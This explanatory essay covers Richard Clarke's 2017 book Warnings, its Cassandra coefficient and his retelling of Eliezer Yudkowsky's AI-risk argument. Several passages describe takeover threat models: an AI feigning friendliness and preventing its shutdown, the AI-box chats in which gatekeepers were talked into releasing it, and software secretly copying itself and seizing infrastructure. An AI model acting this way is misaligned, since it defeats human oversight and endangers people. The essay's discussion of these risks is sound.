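# Richard A. Clarke's 2017 interviews and talks on AI risk

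## Richard Clarke, the book and its test for ignored warnings

Richard A. Clarke is an American security official and writer who served on the White House National Security Council for ten years and ran its counterterrorism work before the attacks of September 11, 2001. In May 2017 he and a former colleague, R.P. Eddy, published *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a book about experts who foresaw disasters but could not get anyone to act in time. Clarke and Eddy call such an expert a Cassandra, after the Trojan princess of Greek myth whom Apollo cursed to foresee disasters and never be believed. Half of the book is about living people whose predictions may or may not come true. One of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that an advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. In the months after publication Clarke, who was known for his work on terrorism and cyberwar,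 discussed the book on podcasts and radio, in videos and at universities, and explained Yudkowsky's argument to general audiences.

### Clarke and the al-Qaeda warnings

Clarke worked at the State Department under Ronald Reagan. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences profile *Richard A. Clarke*, George H. W. Bush appointed him to chair the Counterterrorism Security Group in 1992, and Bill Clinton made him National Coordinator for Security, Infrastructure Protection and Counterterrorism in 1998. George W. Bush's team kept him on.

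On January 25, 2001, five days after Bush's inauguration, Clarke sent the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, a memo asking for an urgent cabinet-level review of al-Qaeda. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, he wanted the cabinet members to decide whether al-Qaeda was "a first order threat" or a modest worry inflated by "chicken little" alarmists. (In 2017, Clarke regularly used "Chicken Little" to mean a person whose warning is false.) The Commission also reported that in March he told Rice he thought al-Qaeda had cells inside the United States. The cabinet-level meeting took place on September 4. Clarke wrote to Rice again that day, asking what decision makers would wish they had done if hundreds of Americans were killed in the future.

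Clarke's hosts in 2017 simplified this history. WBUR's *Cautioning Against Future Catastrophes* (2017) introduced him as the man who warned the White House about al-Qaeda "and was ignored", and the host of The Jordan Harbinger Show, a podcast, told listeners that Clarke had predicted the bin Laden attack. In the Commission's account, Rice never answered the January memo directly, but she and her deputy began working through its items, and on September 4 the cabinet members approved a draft directive against al-Qaeda that Clarke considered much the same as his own plan of December 2000. Clarke had asked in May or June to move to cybersecurity. He told Harbinger that he gave his reasons bluntly and that the request shocked his superiors, but Rice told the Commission that he never expressed any frustration to her.

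Clarke also claims less for himself than his hosts claimed for him. In the opening chapter of *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy deny that September 11 was their reason for writing the book. Clarke adds there that plenty of others were sounding the alarm by 2001, including the CIA director, George Tenet. They had strategic warning, meaning that they knew the enemy's intent, but lacked tactical warning of the time, place and method.

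After the attacks Clarke became Bush's special adviser on cybersecurity. MIT Seminar XXI's *Richard Clarke Session Overview* credits him with the country's first national strategy for defending cyberspace. By his own account he resigned the day after Bush signed it, because he thought the coming invasion of Iraq was stupid and counterproductive. By 2017 he was running Good Harbor, a cybersecurity consultancy, and advising Versive, a Seattle company that sold AI-based security. He had then worked on cybersecurity for about fifteen years, which is a different field from AI research.

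Eddy also worked at the National Security Council early on, but his career was more diplomatic. Ergo's *R.P. Eddy* lists later posts as chief of staff to Richard Holbrooke, the US ambassador to the United Nations, and as a senior policy officer to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general. In 2017 Eddy, whose degree is in neuroscience, was chief executive of Ergo, a business intelligence firm.

Yudkowsky was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that he had co-founded. In a commentary for the technology news site GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy call him "a divisive figure" and say he coined the term "friendly AI" for systems designed from the start with ethics compatible with humanity's. Yudkowsky did divide opinion. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet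 Goblins*, for example, counted him among the smart people who believe preposterous things.

His warning is about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at intellectual work. The GeekWire commentary puts the threshold at an AI "smarter" than its human creators. Clarke set it higher in a video for the online publisher Big Think, where he described programs significantly smarter than people, including people with computers to help them.

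### Fourteen people

The first half of *Warnings* describes seven disasters and, for each, someone who foresaw it. The disasters are Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, the flooding of New Orleans in Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima meltdowns, mining disasters in West Virginia, the rise of the terrorist group ISIS, Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme and the financial crisis of 2008. The second half covers seven threats that had not yet materialised, each with a possible Cassandra.

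| Threat | Possible Cassandra | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI theorist |
| Gene editing | Jennifer Doudna | Biochemist, co-inventor of the CRISPR-Cas9 method |
| Sea-level rise | James Hansen | Climate scientist, formerly of NASA |
| Pandemic disease | Laurie Garrett | Journalist who warned early about HIV/AIDS |
| Nuclear winter | Alan Robock | Climate scientist |
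| Internet of Things | Joe Weiss | Engineer, expert on the security of industrial control systems |
| Asteroid impact | David Morrison | NASA astrophysicist |

Clarke himself named Yudkowsky, Doudna, Hansen and Morrison in his talks and writing that year. For the other three, InsideHook's *‘Warnings’ Delivered by New Book* identifies Robock, Lawfare's *Joe Weiss* confirms that Weiss is in the book, and EU-Digest's *What if we could have stopped catastrophic disasters* (2018) links Garrett to infectious disease.

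For the half of the book on past cases, Clarke and Eddy needed people whom events had already proved right. For the half on present cases, Clarke told Big Think, they picked the issues first and then looked for someone warning about each. Eddy had to persuade a sceptical Clarke to include AI.

In the book, Clarke and his co-author say they "will not endorse the predictions" in the second seven cases and leave the verdict to the reader. Clarke went further in an essay he wrote alone, *Cultivating Cassandras*, for the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, The Penn Gazette. It puts AI first in its list of present-day predictions and concludes from these cases that society is failing to act on the advice of experts "who are very likely to be right". That endorses the predictions, or comes close to it, though it doesn't single out any one expert.

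### The Cassandra coefficient

Clarke and Eddy drew up a checklist of traits that the first seven cases, all from the past, had in common, and applied it to the second seven. They called the checklist the Cassandra coefficient. The traits fall into four groups.

The first covers the warning itself. One factor is whether the event would be the first of its kind, since people discount what has never happened. The book calls this "initial occurrence syndrome", though Clarke usually said "first occurrence syndrome" when speaking. Another factor is outlandishness, when a forecast sounds like the plot of a film. A third, magnitude overload, concerns disasters so large that people struggle to take them in.

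The next factors concern the decision makers. Diffusion of responsibility means that nobody clearly owns the problem. At MIT, Clarke gave the example of the credit bureau Equifax, where a data scientist repeatedly warned that hackers could get in but several people shared the duty to act, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. Agenda inertia means that leaders who arrive with their own plans are reluctant to drop them for somebody else's emergency, which is how Clarke explained the Bush team's slowness over al-Qaeda. Ideological response rejection means that an audience that hates taxes or regulation will be slow to accept a problem that only taxes or regulation can fix.

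The third group is about the person giving the warning. At MIT, Clarke insisted that a Cassandra must be an acknowledged expert in the field of the warning and must work from data. The checklist also counts an off-putting personality in the person's favour. In Clarke's experience, expert outliers are often difficult people, and they get more difficult as others dismiss them.

The last part of the test concerns the critics. For a threat like AI, the most important factor here is scientific reticence, the reluctance of experts to endorse a conclusion before they have the usual proof, even when that may mean waiting too long. Critics may also have a personal or professional stake in the warning being wrong, or they may not be experts themselves.

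Reviewers count 24 factors. Clarke said on the Harbinger podcast that "it's like a 22 box matrix", then described four or five boxes in each of four columns, which makes twenty at most, so he was evidently talking from memory. The exact count matters little because nobody adds up the boxes. The Washington Times (2017) explains that the user rates each of the four groups as high, medium, low or absent. *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, Garber's (2017) review for the defence journal *PRISM*, reports that Clarke and his co-author disclaim any algorithm and rely on the analyst's subjective judgement. The word "coefficient" is therefore misleading. A high mark for Yudkowsky would be a reason to examine his argument closely, but it would not imply any particular probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

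It is also unclear what the scores measure. In the book, a high score suggests both that a warning is probably accurate and that people are liable to ignore it. Many of the factors bear only on the second. A warning of an unprecedented disaster is easy to ignore if no official is responsible for dealing with it and the person giving the warning is abrasive, whether or not the disaster is coming. Expertise and data are the main factors that bear on accuracy, and many experts with data have been wrong.

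Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who picks stocks for a living, notes that thousands of competent people warn about one company or another. The reviewer could see little difference between the warnings that came true and those that did not. Finding one would require running the checklist on a good number of failed alarms as well as the book's seven successes, and the book gives failed alarms little space. The reviewer also tried the test on Madoff, one of the book's successes. The warning rated high on the criteria for the person giving it, moderate on those for the decision makers and low on the other two groups, which would have given it a somewhat low priority. Clarke and Eddy would presumably score it differently, which would mean that two careful readers can get different answers from the same checklist.

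### Robert Ford and the rise of ISIS

Clarke gives his fullest short illustration of the four groups in another Big Think video, where he tells the story of Robert Ford, who became US ambassador to Syria shortly before the civil war there.

Ford scored well on the test's criteria for the person giving the warning. He was a career diplomat who had lived and worked in the Middle East for decades and spoke several dialects of Arabic, so he could follow conversations in a market. In Damascus he concluded that there was a vacuum, and that unless the United States backed the opposition to President Assad, a new terrorist organisation would fill it in both Syria and Iraq, where the Shia government was alienating the Sunnis. He predicted that this group would hold territory larger than many countries, with cities of more than a million people.

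The warning was hard to believe because no terrorist group had ever run a state. The decision makers were President Obama and his advisers, whom Ford urged to give the Syrian opposition serious training and equipment. Clarke says they assumed, without quite saying so, that Ford was exaggerating. As for the critics, the US government shared Ford's analysis with Israel, Jordan, Britain and Germany, and none of them reached the same conclusion until ISIS had taken the cities.

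Ford's forecast was remarkable, but using it to demonstrate the test depends on hindsight. Four well-informed allies disagreed with him, and a mistaken ambassador would have met the same disagreement. Clarke's version also contains no data in the sense he insisted on at MIT, only the trained judgement of a man who knew the region. That judgement may be good evidence, but accepting it makes "data-driven" a looser requirement than it sounds.

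Joshua Sinai, who reviewed the book for The Washington Times, doubts its claim that arming the Free Syrian Army would have kept ISIS from taking over the opposition, since that army included substantial elements of the Syrian Muslim Brotherhood. Ford could have been right about what was coming but wrong about how to stop it, and the checklist provides no good way to judge the warning separately from the remedy.

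### The National Warning Office

Clarke proposed a National Warning Office inside the Executive Office of the President, where it could look across all departments. He argued in the Penn Gazette that senior officials are too busy to look for extra problems, and that governments usually set up a unit for a danger only after someone has discovered it. He admired one exception, the Epidemic Intelligence Service, the federal "disease detectives" who look for new outbreaks, and wanted the new office to do similar work for every kind of disaster.

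The office's mandate would be broad, "even intentionally vague", but it would search only for possible disasters that no part of government was addressing, and leave out ongoing problems such as obesity. Clarke also wanted it to encourage managers to tolerate dissent and warnings from qualified experts, and to train a small group from every cabinet agency to share information and to recognise what he and Eddy call sentinel intelligence, the ability to spot danger before others do.

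One of the book's own cases suggests a difficulty with the proposed office. Charlie Allen, who foresaw the invasion of Kuwait, was already the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a post that grew out of the inquiry into Pearl Harbor. He issued a formal warning of war in July 1990, but people at the CIA told him it would not happen. Bayesian Investor thought the new office was cheap enough to be worth trying, but saw little in the book to suggest that it would make much difference. Garber pointed out that federal agencies already employ experts on pandemics, asteroids and rising seas, and that those experts lack resources.

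## The Big Think video and the GeekWire article on superintelligence

Clarke gave his fullest spoken account of AI risk in *3 Dire Warnings That Could Stop Global Catastrophe*, a video for Big Think. The account comes between a discussion of gene editing and remarks about robots and jobs. The video's date is uncertain, but he probably recorded it around the middle of 2017, since he is promoting the book and seems to refer to a project that Google publicised that May. He must have recorded it before October 2020, when Jennifer Doudna won the Nobel Prize he predicts for her.

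Big Think's editors added a description that doesn't quite match Clarke's words. They open with low-probability events, such as an asteroid strike, that deserve attention because of their scale, but Clarke gives no probability for an AI disaster. The editors also describe the danger as AI that writes software better than people do, which is only the start of Clarke's scenario.

### The "unplug it" objection

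Clarke did not want AI in the book. He told Eddy that he didn't think it was a problem, because if a computer acts up, "you can unplug it". Eddy asked in reply who was talking about the danger. The names were Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, whom Clarke describes as prominent people with a general concern, not experts in AI. Clarke then agreed to look for an expert who was predicting a disaster, and they found Yudkowsky.

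RealClearLife's interview with Eddy, published on May 24, 2017 and now on InsideHook, is consistent with this story. The interviewer reports that Eddy lies awake over the prospect of a superintelligent computer that sees no efficient purpose for humanity. The interviewer also cites the same three men, calling them "major experts". However, Clarke is the only source for how Eddy won the argument.

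By Clarke's account, the fame of three men who were not AI researchers changed his mind. That is a fair reason to look into a subject, which is all he says he agreed to do, but it doesn't answer his objection that someone could unplug the computer. Clarke remarks that he obviously hadn't understood the issue, but he never tells viewers why unplugging it would fail, and many of them must have had the same thought.

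Yudkowsky answered this objection in an early 2018 podcast, transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*. Harris, a neuroscientist and author, put it to him in the words of the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who would unplug a misbehaving AI or shoot it. Yudkowsky replied that Tyson had not asked what he would do if he were in the box and smarter than the person holding the gun. In that position, Tyson would hardly start by making threats. An AI with almost any goal would do better to seem friendly, since people give more resources to a system they trust. It would also have a reason to prevent a shutdown even if it didn't fear death. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine whose only goal is to bring coffee can't do so once it's shut down.

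Yudkowsky had tried to demonstrate the point years earlier. A member of a mailing list insisted that he could always keep an AI in its box, so Yudkowsky played the AI in an online chat and promised to pay him $10 if he failed to talk his way out. The man let him out. So did a second man, with $20 at stake, who had thought that not even a superintelligence could persuade him. The rules barred both sides from revealing the conversation. Two secret conversations with volunteers are weak evidence about what would happen in a real laboratory, but they suggest that people can be wrong about what would persuade them.

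The reply assumes an AI that is smarter than its guards and has a goal that a shutdown would block. Pulling the plug worked for the software Clarke knew in 2017. The disagreement is over whether people would notice in time that they could no longer shut an AI down.

### Clarke's scenario

Clarke introduces the scenario as Yudkowsky's, but he moves in and out of his own voice as he tells it.

| Step | Whose claim it is |
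|---|---|
| AI writes complex and perhaps encrypted software that people do not understand and cannot deal with | Yudkowsky's scenario, though Clarke adds in his own voice that this future is "just around the corner" |
| AI at Google already writes software for further AI, and people there fear that they don't fully understand how | Clarke's |
| AI jumps to superintelligence, possibly overnight | Yudkowsky's, according to Clarke |
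| People put AI onto the networks that run critical infrastructure and, in the worst case, lose control of it | Clarke names nobody |
| In still worse cases, AI decides that it doesn't need humans at all | Clarke calls this the fear that drives Yudkowsky |
| Countries agree by treaty to limit AI development, with observation to make sure that AI stays within the limits | Yudkowsky's, according to Clarke |

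The step about infrastructure sounds most like Clarke himself, given his work on cybersecurity. In his version, people make the crucial mistake when they connect the AI, which would suggest keeping it disconnected as a simple precaution. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky rejects this, saying that isolation would not protect people from a system significantly smarter than they are. He also saw no continuity between stopping malicious code and stopping a superintelligence, and did not expect better antivirus software to lead to a way of stopping a superintelligence.

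Clarke does not vouch for the whole scenario. He notes that viewers have seen the plot in films, and concludes that people like Yudkowsky "need to be listened to" and that others should examine their theories and data, even when they hold a minority view among experts. He is more cautious here than in his Penn Gazette essay. He is just as noncommittal about whether robots, which he calls a corollary of AI, might put people out of work permanently or create new jobs as earlier machines did, saying "we don't know who's right".

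### What Google had built

Clarke presents only one part of the scenario, his remark about Google, as already happening. He almost certainly meant AutoML, a project of the Google Brain research group. *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* (Le and Zoph, 2017) described it on May 17, the day Google's chief executive presented it at a developer conference.

Engineers normally design a neural network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, by hand. This is slow because a typical ten-layer network has about ten billion possible designs. In AutoML, one network, the controller, proposes an architecture for a "child" network. The system trains the child and measures its accuracy on data held back from training. The controller uses the score to improve its next proposal, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture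 Search with Reinforcement Learning*, had used this method to produce an image-recognition network that rivalled the best human designs.

Clarke was therefore right that AI at Google was helping to make AI. But "writing software" overstates it, because the controller picked the layout of a network for a task people had set. It did not write programs in general or redesign itself. The experiments also tied up 800 powerful graphics processors for weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In November 2017, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledged in *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* that the early results came only from small academic datasets.

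Clarke's claim that people at Google were afraid is harder to support. Le and Zoph both laughed when MIT Technology Review asked whether they were putting themselves out of a job. The closest evidence for the claim concerns a network for predicting the next word in a text. The controller had included a multiplication step that human designers rarely used, perhaps because they saw no obvious benefit in it. "In a sense it found something we didn't know about," Le told the magazine, calling this striking. He and Zoph wanted to analyse such designs carefully to understand them better, but they also pointed out that human researchers had recently suggested a simpler form of the same idea and explained why it might help.

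Clarke may have heard worries in private. In public, the researchers seemed pleased, and the company wanted AutoML to spread. Google's *Making AI work for everyone* expresses the hope that AutoML would give many more people an ability that only a few PhDs then had.

### The GeekWire article

Clarke and Eddy both signed the GeekWire commentary, so it is unclear which lines are Clarke's. It discusses Yudkowsky at greater length than the video does, and its account of his views is gloomier. In the video, Clarke stresses that Yudkowsky does not think disaster is inevitable, while in the commentary, Clarke and Eddy report that Yudkowsky is "pretty sure he will fail" and considers humanity likely doomed.

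They start with the ordinary AI of the day, which traded stocks or ran voice commands, and then turn to machine learning. They think its capacity for self-improvement sets AI apart from every other invention. Computers that teach themselves would eventually lead to superintelligence, which might solve ageing, energy and food shortages and would keep rewriting its own source code. They leave open whether its intelligence would then grow gradually or within a second of somebody switching it on.

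The route to catastrophe also differs from the one in the video. Clarke and Eddy describe software that uses the internet to seize control of power grids, telecommunications and factories, without waiting for people to hand them over. It might first copy itself secretly onto servers around the world, which partly answers Clarke's old objection because there would no longer be one machine to unplug. It might also build robots or quietly influence people's decisions. It need not have any opinion about humanity. They quote Yudkowsky's line that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that people consist of atoms it can use for something else. This is closer to Yudkowsky's thinking than Clarke's phrase about an AI that decides it doesn't need humans, which suggests that the machine has judged them.

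On Clarke and Eddy's account, Yudkowsky's remedy is to build something like ethics into an AI from the start, because it will be too late to add safeguards once the AI can broadly reprogram itself. He told them that superintelligence could be five, forty or sixty years away, that nobody knows which, and that by the time people do know it will be too late to act. They report that he and his supporters regard "wait and see" as a "Kevorkian prescription", after the American doctor who helped patients to die.

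The GeekWire article does not propose a treaty. It argues that people will almost certainly pursue superintelligence despite any warnings, and that no supranational organisation can track all the attempts, some of which are covert. It gives no evidence of covert attempts. If the argument is right, the treaty in Clarke's video would be very hard to enforce, because enforcement depends on observers knowing who is building what. Clarke seems to have proposed the two remedies within months of each other, and he never explained how they fit together.

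### McCluskey's two corrections

Peter McCluskey, the investor who writes Bayesian Investor, thought the book portrayed Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well, but he found two places where its authors sounded confused.

According to the book, nearly every computer scientist and neuroscientist with expertise in the field expects an intelligence explosion within seventy years, and most expect it by 2040. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI gets rapidly better at improving itself. McCluskey answers that fewer than half of the experts predict one. He suggests that the book may have confused an intelligence explosion with human-level AI, which more experts expect, but he thinks the book understates the doubts about that too. The claim isn't in the GeekWire article, where it would have seemed at odds with Yudkowsky's insistence that nobody knows the date.

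The other mistake does appear in the GeekWire article. Clarke and Eddy write there, as in the book, that Yudkowsky envisions "a system of checks and balances" to keep the AI's growth auditable and controllable. It seemed to McCluskey that they had borrowed this idea from politics without enough thought. Checks and balances work between parties of roughly equal power, but in Yudkowsky's scenario the AI is so far ahead that people would be like mice trying to restrain humans with checks and balances. McCluskey knew of one book, *Beyond AI*, that recommends something similar, but its argument depends on denying that a single AI could take over the world.

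He is right about the phrase, though "auditable" is easier to defend. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky hopes for an AI whose thinking runs in a channel narrow enough for its builders to understand. Clarke and Eddy may have heard something like that from him and described it with a constitutional metaphor. McCluskey's overall verdict was mildly kind. He thought the two errors mattered but were less embarrassing than a typical layman's interpretation of Yudkowsky's ideas.

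### Yudkowsky in his own words

Clarke and Eddy are most reliable on the danger of waiting. In October 2017 Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a human's breadth of ability, and he summarised it for Harris. When psychologists let smoke into a room with three people in it, somebody reacts only about a third of the time, because each sees the others staying calm. A fire alarm lets everyone leave without looking foolish, and Yudkowsky expected no event in AI to do the same. He also did not trust experts who felt that the technology was far off, citing one of the Wright brothers, who guessed that flight was fifty years away two years before they flew. These cases are striking, but Yudkowsky chose them, and many technologies that felt fifty years away did take that long.

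Clarke's "overnight" is also fair. Yudkowsky told Harris that a jump in a few hours or a day was "not out of the question", and that even a year would be very short. His example was AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started from scratch and surpassed centuries of human skill at the game of Go in less than a day. Because AlphaZero had become superhuman without deeply redesigning itself, he now thought it more likely that an AI could become dangerous with much less self-improvement than he had assumed ten years before. Clarke's emphasis on software writing software, and the GeekWire passages about an AI rewriting its own code, reflect Yudkowsky's earlier view. DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017, too late for the book to cover it.

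Clarke and Eddy are misleading about what makes the problem hard. They write that the answer "is one of morality" and that programmers must give AI a set of ethical codes. Yudkowsky told Harris that the moral side was no less important but that the technical side was harder. He gave the example of putting two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate without destroying the world, a task with no moral content. An AI able to do that would have to invent new biotechnology, and preventing its own shutdown or building fortresses around the strawberries might help it succeed. He guessed that getting it to do the job and nothing else was at least 90% of the work. Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to make an advanced AI reliably follow any rule, but a reader of the GeekWire article could easily suppose that the main task is to agree on the right ones.

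Yudkowsky did not think the task was impossible, which helps to reconcile his hope in the video with his pessimism on GeekWire. A textbook from sixty years in the future might make it look fairly simple, but he feared that a careless version of the technology would arrive two years before a safe one.

The treaty is the oddest part of Clarke's account. Yudkowsky proposed nothing like it in two hours with Harris. He said that he had much clearer ideas about the technical problem than about the social one, and that there was no point in discussing an arms race while nobody knew how to build a safe AI. He suggested that the builders of the first general AI should end the race by using it only to install off switches in the world's graphics processors and shut the processors down if anyone seemed to be building something too intelligent. He may have discussed treaties with Clarke and Eddy in private,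 or Clarke, a former State Department official, may have described a worry about uncontrolled development in the arms-control terms he knew.

If so, Yudkowsky later came to a similar position. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, summed up their position in his introduction by saying that humanity is on a path to extinction unless countries quickly agree to a binding freeze on most advanced AI research. A freeze is stricter than the limits Clarke described, but it is the same kind of remedy. It has little in common with the GeekWire article's programme of building superintelligence with the right ethics from the start.

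### Software and limits in 2026

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Clarke's "around the corner" was about right. The unease he attributed to Google has also become easier to document. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and that outsiders are right to be concerned. He was referring to the systems themselves, not the programs they write.

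No treaty caps the abilities of AI, but the idea of agreed limits now has support inside the industry. Around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. These commitments are voluntary, whereas Clarke had in mind a treaty between governments. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so observers of the kind Clarke described would have no common limit to check.

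## The Jordan Harbinger interview on why unprecedented threats are dismissed

In an interview of about an hour for The Jordan Harbinger Show, Clarke explained at length why people ignore warnings. He spent only one sentence on AI, but much of the rest applies to Yudkowsky's warning, since nobody has ever seen a superintelligence.

The transcript comes from The Jordan Harbinger Show's *620* (2022), a rebroadcast released that February. The interview first appeared on August 22, 2017, as The Art of Charm's *645* (2017), when Harbinger hosted that podcast. Clarke refers to the Trump administration's first six months and says that 44 states have refused to give voter data to the president's election commission. On July 6, Griffiths (2017), in *44 States Stand Up to the White House?*, called that count the week's biggest headline, so Clarke and Harbinger probably talked in July or August.

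### Kuwait and Fukushima

Clarke thinks first occurrence syndrome is subconscious. People agree that history is a list of things that happened for the first time, but when they hear a specific forecast, some part of them still thinks "it never happened before". He thinks objections to spending or regulation are more conscious.

One of Clarke's examples is Charlie Allen's warning of war in July 1990. Allen had noticed unusual Iraqi troop movements, ordered more satellite photographs and intercepts, and concluded that Saddam Hussein meant to occupy Kuwait. Saddam was hiding his army, which a ruler who only wanted to frighten his neighbour would have displayed, and he was moving things that an army moves only for a real war. According to Clarke, people at the CIA replied that no Arab nation had ever invaded another, and that Arabs don't fight in the desert in July, when it is 130 degrees. Allen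 asked what was wrong with the data, and Clarke says nobody could tell him.

Clarke adds that Saddam later told American interrogators that a phone call from President Bush would have stopped him. Saddam was a prisoner by then and may not have given a reliable account of his intentions.

In the Fukushima story, a Japanese civil engineer objects to the nuclear plant's site at a public hearing. A tsunami had struck there 400 years earlier, and he had found an old plaque on the hill with a warning not to build homes below it. Officials found the 400 quiet years reassuring. The details are uncertain. In The Penn Gazette, Clarke calls the person who warned about Fukushima a seismologist, and McCluskey's Bayesian Investor review dates the tsunami that planners overlooked to the year 869. On either date, the 2011 tsunami was not the first, as Clarke concedes. He says what matters is whether such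 an event is within the decision-makers' experience, which can include something a grandfather told them about.

The syndrome can't be the whole explanation, because officials believed at least one person who gave a similar tsunami warning, and they adequately protected another nuclear site. McCluskey looked in the book for what had made the difference and found only that the successful person seemed more confident, or maybe louder.

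Both of Clarke's examples also involve solid evidence. Allen had intelligence on the troops, and the engineer had evidence of an earlier wave. That evidence made their warnings worth believing, but the people who dismissed them gave too much weight to the lack of a precedent.

### *The Terminator* and other films

When Harbinger brought up forecasts that sound outlandish, Clarke replied that several of the book's experts were warning of something that had happened only in films. David Morrison had struggled for twenty years to get people to take asteroid impacts seriously, and had to contend with two bad Hollywood movies. Sea-level rise reminds people of *Waterworld*. When Clarke and Eddy say that AI combined with robotics could have "a bad result", people think of *The Terminator*. Harbinger joked that we need better movies, and Clarke answered that people need to separate the movies from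 reality.

Clarke is right that a film is not evidence against a forecast, but films may also make the danger easier to believe in, because anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can picture a hostile machine. The bigger problem may be that it is the wrong picture. Clarke's own sentence ties the danger to robots, whereas the software in the GeekWire article could do its damage over the internet and might build robots later. A listener who decided that killer robots were a long way off could mistakenly dismiss the warning.

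When people tell Clarke that something couldn't happen, he asks what prevents it. They usually point to some system, so he asks how a malevolent person could get around it, and "if people are frank, they always admit there's a way". This approach would have helped with his own old objection about unplugging the computer, since an off switch is a system of this kind. Asking how a clever adversary would defeat it leads to roughly the answer that Yudkowsky gave Sam Harris. Clarke doesn't make this connection, mention Yudkowsky or describe his scenario.

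### The travel ban

An event that has never happened may still happen, but the lack of a precedent is not evidence that it will. Clarke had criticised the administration's plan to prevent terrorism by keeping out people from six countries. He argued that nobody from those countries had ever committed a terrorist attack in the United States. Harbinger challenged him, asking whether that was just first occurrence bias. "Sure," Clarke said, and then asked for data, a reason to believe in the risk, and a risk analysis.

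Clarke had overstated the record. In November 2016 a student from Somalia, one of the six countries, injured about a dozen people at Ohio State University in an attack that the FBI thought ISIS might have inspired. But Clarke's reply to Harbinger is still good, because he asks people who claim there is a danger to give evidence for it. He also demanded evidence for the administration's belief that three to five million people had voted fraudulently.

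The reply also implies that pointing out the syndrome removes one bad reason for rejecting a warning but adds nothing in the warning's favour. A critic who dismisses Yudkowsky only because no machine has ever wiped anyone out is repeating the CIA's mistake over Kuwait, but one who asks for his data and risk analysis is doing what Clarke did with the travel ban.

Elsewhere in the interview Clarke puts the burden of proof on the doubters. Somebody once brought him a theory that the journalist Michael Hastings, who died in a car crash, had been murdered. Another theory linked the Oklahoma City bombing to Ramzi Yousef, who attacked the World Trade Center in 1993, because one of the American bombers had been in the same Philippine city as Yousef at the same time. Clarke tried to disprove both theories and couldn't, and he says that in such cases "you have to hold the door open". By that rule he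 would also have to stay open to the travel ban, since nobody can prove that no future attacker will come from those six countries. The two positions are consistent if more harmful actions require more evidence, because shutting out whole nationalities does far more harm than keeping an open mind. Clarke never says this outright, though it would fit his advice on how to respond to a warning.

### Clarke's tests and the Madoff case

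Harbinger asked how leaders can tell a real Cassandra from a kook. Clarke would first check whether the person is a recognised expert in the field, rather than someone who woke at two in the morning with a premonition. Next he would ask why the other experts don't see the danger. He says somebody always sees it first, but a real Cassandra has data. He would bring in experts from that field and related ones to test the data, repeat the work and collect more. He would also ask what the person stands to gain, and would doubt someone who holds the patent on the remedy more than a citizen with no stake in it.

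If no expert can credibly fault the data, or if doubt remains, Clarke would start planning for the danger without waiting for certainty. He would review the issue continuously or periodically, choose some hedge against it, and do more if further data confirmed the warning.

Clarke's example of a credible outsider is Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston who noticed that Bernard Madoff's investors made money whether the stock market rose or fell. Markopolos calculated how improbable this was and year after year took the results to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets. According to Clarke, the SEC's lawyers were poor at maths and could not believe that Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ exchange, would commit fraud. Clarke thinks they would have paid more attention if an old law school friend had introduced Markopolos.

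The SEC's inspector general later found some support for this. According to *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, enforcement staff doubted the complaints partly because Madoff seemed reputable and did not fit the profile of someone running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Markopolos (2009), in *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, told the Senate that the inspector general's report was accurate.

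But the SEC investigated Markopolos's 2005 complaint, and its staff asked much the same questions that Clarke recommends. SEC examiners discussed the complaint that November in *RE*, an email exchange (Lamore, Nee and colleagues, 2005). Peter Lamore, who had recently inspected Madoff's firm, wrote that Markopolos was on "a fishing expedition" and wanted to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud. He also thought the examiners understood Madoff's operations in more detail than Markopolos did, and that what they knew refuted most of the allegations.

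Meaghan Cheung, the lawyer running the investigation, relied on that advice, according to the *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung* by her own lawyers, Morvillo Abramowitz. The examiners assured her team that Madoff's trades were real, and one said Markopolos didn't know they took place in Europe. Madoff also falsely claimed under oath that they took place there. Her lawyers deny that his reputation influenced her.

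Lamore was unfair about the money, but he had some basis for seeing a financial motive. In the complaint, quoted in Skinner (2008), Markopolos says that the SEC pays no reward for exposing a Ponzi scheme and that he is reporting this one because "it's the right thing to do". But his covering email also mentioned the bounty he might claim if Madoff turned out to be trading ahead of his customers' orders instead. Markopolos later urged the Senate to create a wider bounty programme for people who report fraud to the SEC. Bounties bring in more warnings, but by Clarke's test they also make each warning slightly more suspect.

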